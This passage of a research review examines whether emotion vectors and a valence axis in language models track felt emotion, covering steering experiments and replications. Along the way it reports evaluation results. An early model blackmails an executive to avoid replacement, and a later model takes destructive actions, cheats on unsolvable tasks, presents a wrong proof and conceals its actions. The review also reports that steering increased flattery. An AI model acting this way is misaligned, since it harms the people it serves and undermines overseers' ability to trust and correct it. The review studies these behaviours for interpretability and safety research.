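The cleanup made little difference to the main result. Sofroniew and colleagues reached the same qualitative findings with the raw vectors, and in a replication discussed below, cleaning raised the correlation with human valence ratings only from 0.68 to 0.72. The properties it removed therefore didn't produce the match with the ratings. The properties it couldn't remove are more worrying as rival explanations, and Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some confounds probably remain.

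### One digit and a change of mood

The researchers also tested whether the vectors respond to meaning as well as words. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol or a dangerous 8,000. Early layers show no systematic difference between the two versions, but in later layers the "terrified" vector gives a higher reading for the dangerous dose. Word valence can't explain this result, because the prompts differ by only one digit. The result fits Keeman's finding that probes can identify emotions in scenes without emotion words.

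Context changed the readings in other prompts too. In one pair, a user says that their marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In later layers, the difference in "happy" readings persisted throughout that description. When the researchers compared "feeling" an emotion with "not feeling" it, both versions gave positive readings at the emotion word in early layers, but the reading for the negated version fell almost to zero in later layers. Zero is a sensible result for a single emotion, but on a valence axis "not happy" should usually have a negative reading.

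The readings also depend on whose turn it is. For eight prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, readings at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (r = 0.11) with those at the colon that introduces the assistant's reply. The colon readings predicted readings during the reply better (r = 0.87) than the readings at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). At the colon, a vector may therefore reflect the tone of the text the model is about to write rather than an evaluation of what it has just read.

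### Steering particular emotions

An experiment on Sonnet 4.5's preferences suggests that valence affects its choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Across activities, the correlation with Elo score was 0.71 for the "blissful" vector's reading and −0.74 for the "hostile" vector's.

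They then steered with 35 emotion vectors, one at a time, on the tokens that described half the activities. "Blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time when steered with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's readings had matched the original scores.

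The results differed in a test of blackmail, in which an early version of the model played an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, while steering towards "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero. These two results are consistent with an effect of valence, but steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, and steering away from "nervous" increased it. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that valence alone is not enough to drive the behaviour.

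Neither experiment isolates the valence axis. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that the researchers steered only with vectors for specific emotions, never along the first component. That component accounts for about a quarter of the variance among the emotion vectors, so on average about three-quarters of a vector's squared length lies in other directions. "Blissful" and "hostile" differ in attitude toward other people as well as in valence, and either difference might make an activity more or less attractive. A more informative experiment would split each vector into its part along the valence axis and the remainder, then steer with each part separately at the same strength.

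### The same stories design in another model

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction in Gemma 2 27B, an openly released Google model. Hollowell used the base version, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so he had Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 from the same prompt. He read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion. None of the 300 used the emotion's name.

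At a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the first component explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72. The 95% interval, 0.54 to 0.85, includes Anthropic's 0.81. Hollowell shuffled the ratings 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high. The component's correlation with arousal was only −0.13, so it isn't an arousal axis.

The replication shows that the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's training of Claude. It doesn't rule out a confound in the stories, because the new stories came from the same model and the same prompt. If sad stories contain more misfortune, the activations of any model that represents misfortune will reflect that difference.

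To measure how much of the result individual words could explain, Hollowell also repeated the procedure on the same stories with Gemma's static embeddings in place of the activations. The first component still correlated with valence at 0.48. The stories avoid naming the emotion, but words such as "tears" and "laughed" can still indicate it.

Later layers seem to add something beyond the static embeddings. The correlation averages about 0.47 over the first 22 of Gemma's 46 layers, nearly the same as for the static embeddings, then rises to an average of about 0.74 in layers 27 to 34. The size of the gain is uncertain because there are only 45 emotions. With that many, a standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.48 runs from about 0.22 to 0.68. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional method would measure the gain more directly.

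### Where the readings peak

If a vector represents an emotion, its highest readings should come from text about that emotion. Hollowell took readings on 25.1 million tokens from 47,274 documents that weren't part of the stories and examined the highest one for each vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), the highest reading was on a number, a punctuation mark or other symbol, a space, or a function word such as "the". He calls this a minimum because he didn't judge whether the remaining words were relevant. Some of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and both lists included a patent for a combustion engine.

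Random directions peaked on tokens without content 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors in the same analysis. So the emotion vectors do favour words with content, but the difference is less certain than a sample of 171 vectors might suggest, because related vectors can peak on the same token. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit in a placeholder that had replaced a person's name.

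Hollowell also checked the 20 documents with the highest readings for each vector. The emotion's name appeared in only 148 of these 3,420 cases, and the highest reading fell on it in nine of those 148 (6.1%). This is well above chance, since the documents in this group averaged about 1,150 tokens and a token picked at random would land on a word that occurs once only about 0.1% of the time. The rate is still low, which makes sense for vectors fitted to whole stories that avoided the emotion's name. The result is good evidence that the vectors don't simply detect that name. It also shows that the token with the highest reading is a poor guide to where a text expresses an emotion, as Tigges and colleagues' results at commas would suggest.

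Hollowell also correlated the readings of each pair of vectors across tokens in the documents with the highest readings. These correlations closely matched the cosine similarities between the vectors (r = 0.907), which he takes as evidence that the vectors' geometry carries over to natural text. But much of the match could follow from how the readings are calculated. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two vectors' readings would equal their cosine similarity, even on text with no emotional content.

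All these results concern the individual emotion vectors. The valence axis could peak on different tokens.

### Similar correlations, different directions

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote its own set of stories, nine per emotion, and the researchers ran both models on both sets. In their best layers, the first component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72 to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.79 to 0.83 in Gemma. Choosing the best of more than 30 layers makes these figures somewhat flattering.

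The two models reached similar peaks at different depths. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero in the first half of the network and rose above 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, it peaked early and, with the stories that Apertus wrote, fell almost to zero by layer 18 of 42. The overall similarity structure of Gemma's emotion vectors changed little over those layers. Information about valence may therefore have remained in Gemma after valence stopped being the largest difference among the vectors.

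The axis also pointed in different directions from layer to layer. When Apertus processed its own stories, the absolute cosine similarity between the valence axes of any two layers was at most 0.49, so the axes were at least 60 degrees apart. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that this axis could be noise, and using nine stories per emotion makes noise more likely than using 1,200, as Anthropic did. Stories written by Gemma gave a more consistent axis in both models. Comparing the axes from the two sets of stories at the same layer would show directly how much the direction depends on the text.

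A high correlation with human ratings doesn't establish which direction is the right one. For example, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained a small model to find rewards in a maze and extracted an axis from the difference between good and bad outcomes. Hollowell cites an R² of 0.948 between that axis and the valence axis of emotion vectors, while Williams gives their cosine similarity as 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees.

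Both figures can be right if the first measures how similarly the two axes order the emotions. An axis can rank emotion words exactly as people do and still mostly respond to something other than valence. For example, if an axis is 0.12 times the valence axis plus a large component orthogonal to every emotion vector, each emotion vector's projection onto it is 0.12 times its projection onto the valence axis, so the two sets of projections correlate perfectly. On ordinary text, however, the large component could dominate the projection.

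### Emotions or situations

In the Tylenol example, the "terrified" vector responded to a danger that the speaker hadn't noticed, so the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. Peiris (2026) favours this explanation in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* and proposes that the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction fitted to stories about desperation would pick up the lack of options even if the model had no separate representation of desperation.

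Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's safety assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of tests, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards negative ones made them rarer. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Peiris suggests that both put the model in a situation that calls for care. On tasks the model couldn't solve, the "desperate" reading rose while it was stuck and fell once it found a way forward, even by cheating.

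In one of these tasks, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this hard to explain on the emotional account. But a person who wrongly believed they had solved a problem would also feel satisfied, so both accounts predict the result.

Peiris makes a stronger point about valence. Negative emotions made one kind of bad behaviour rarer, while desperation, also negative, preceded another, so valence alone doesn't predict what the model will do. The emotional account can explain this if each emotion has its own effect, though Peiris objects that this makes the account hard to disprove. The assessment also found that emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43 but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22, so the link between preference and valence in Sonnet 4.5 may not hold in later models.

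Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to analyse these episodes and found active features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but didn't report the emotion vector readings. If those readings are flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion vectors don't capture something important to the behaviour. If the readings clearly track those features, the emotional account remains tenable.

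Flat readings would show that the emotion vectors miss something, but not that they represent situations when they do respond. To decide that for the valence axis, one could cross feelings with circumstances:

| | At peace | In dread |
|---|---|---|
| **Many options** | "With five good job offers, she felt at peace." | "With five good job offers, she felt sick with dread." |
| **No way out** | "Trapped by the flood, she felt at peace." | "Trapped by the flood, she felt sick with dread." |

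An axis for felt valence should separate the columns, and one for the situation should separate the rows. A full test would also need versions that convey the feelings without words such as "dread", because an axis for word valence would separate the columns too.

### Representing valence or having it

Even if the axis represents valence, the model might represent it only in the way that a reader knows a character is sad without feeling sad. Williams asks whether the axis plays the functional role of valence, meaning that it affects behaviour and thought as pleasure and displeasure do, whether or not the model has any conscious experience. He objects to the step from representing valence to having something that works like it, not to the claim that the model represents the valence of emotions.

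Williams finds that the axis meets some minimal conditions. It has a positive and a negative end, and its readings vary by degree and change systematically with the model's input, without anyone asking about feelings. But a belief about how good or bad something is would also meet these conditions.

Williams then considers four stricter conditions. Valence should motivate a subject to seek more or less of something, and many theorists think it provides a common scale for comparing very different options. It should also be the subject's own, and it should bias attention, memory and judgement. Williams finds little or no evidence on three of these conditions for the emotion vectors. The evidence counts against ownership, because the same vectors represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters. He notes that this doesn't rule out valence, since whatever makes an emotion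 the model's own could lie elsewhere in the network.

The most direct test he proposes measures motivation. The model chooses among three buttons without being told what they do. One steers it towards the positive end of the axis, one steers it towards the negative end, and one does nothing. The model then presses the same button again or switches. If the axis works like valence, the model should return to the positive button, especially when it starts from a negative state, much as an animal in pain seeks a painkiller. The model writes nothing between choices, so it can't infer its state from its own words.

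Steering in the positive direction might also make the model more agreeable, since steering towards "happy" made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to flatter users. If agreeing meant pressing the same button, that agreeableness would look like motivation. Varying the question so that "yes" sometimes means switching would distinguish the two.

### Results for the valence axis

The table covers the first component of the emotion vectors and marks the results that come only from vectors for individual emotions.

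| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matches human valence ratings better than chance | Passed | r = 0.81 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B, where no shuffle did as well |
| Appears in other models | Passed | Hollowell and van der Ben and colleagues found it in three open models |
| Differs from arousal | Passed | Correlation with arousal of −0.13 in Gemma 2 27B |
| Adds to what individual words show | Probably passed | 0.72, against 0.48 for static embeddings |
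| Keeps its direction across layers | Failed in Apertus-8B | No cosine similarity above 0.49 with the model's own stories |
| Gives the same direction with different stories | Doubtful | The consistency of the axis depended on which model wrote the stories |
| Responds to context and negation | Passed by individual emotion vectors | Tylenol, anniversary and negation prompts |
| Peaks on relevant words | Mostly failed by individual emotion vectors | At least 52% peaked on tokens without conceptual content, against 66% of random directions |
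| Predicts the direction of a behavioural effect | Failed for blackmail, using individual emotion vectors | "Happy" and "sad" both reduced it |
| Changes behaviour when steered by itself | Not tested | Sofroniew and colleagues steered only with individual emotion vectors |
| Separates feelings from circumstances | Not tested | Needs texts that cross the two |
| Separates an author's evaluation from a character's feelings | Not tested | Needs texts such as praise for a film about misery |
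| Motivates the model as valence would | Not tested | Williams proposes the three-button experiment |
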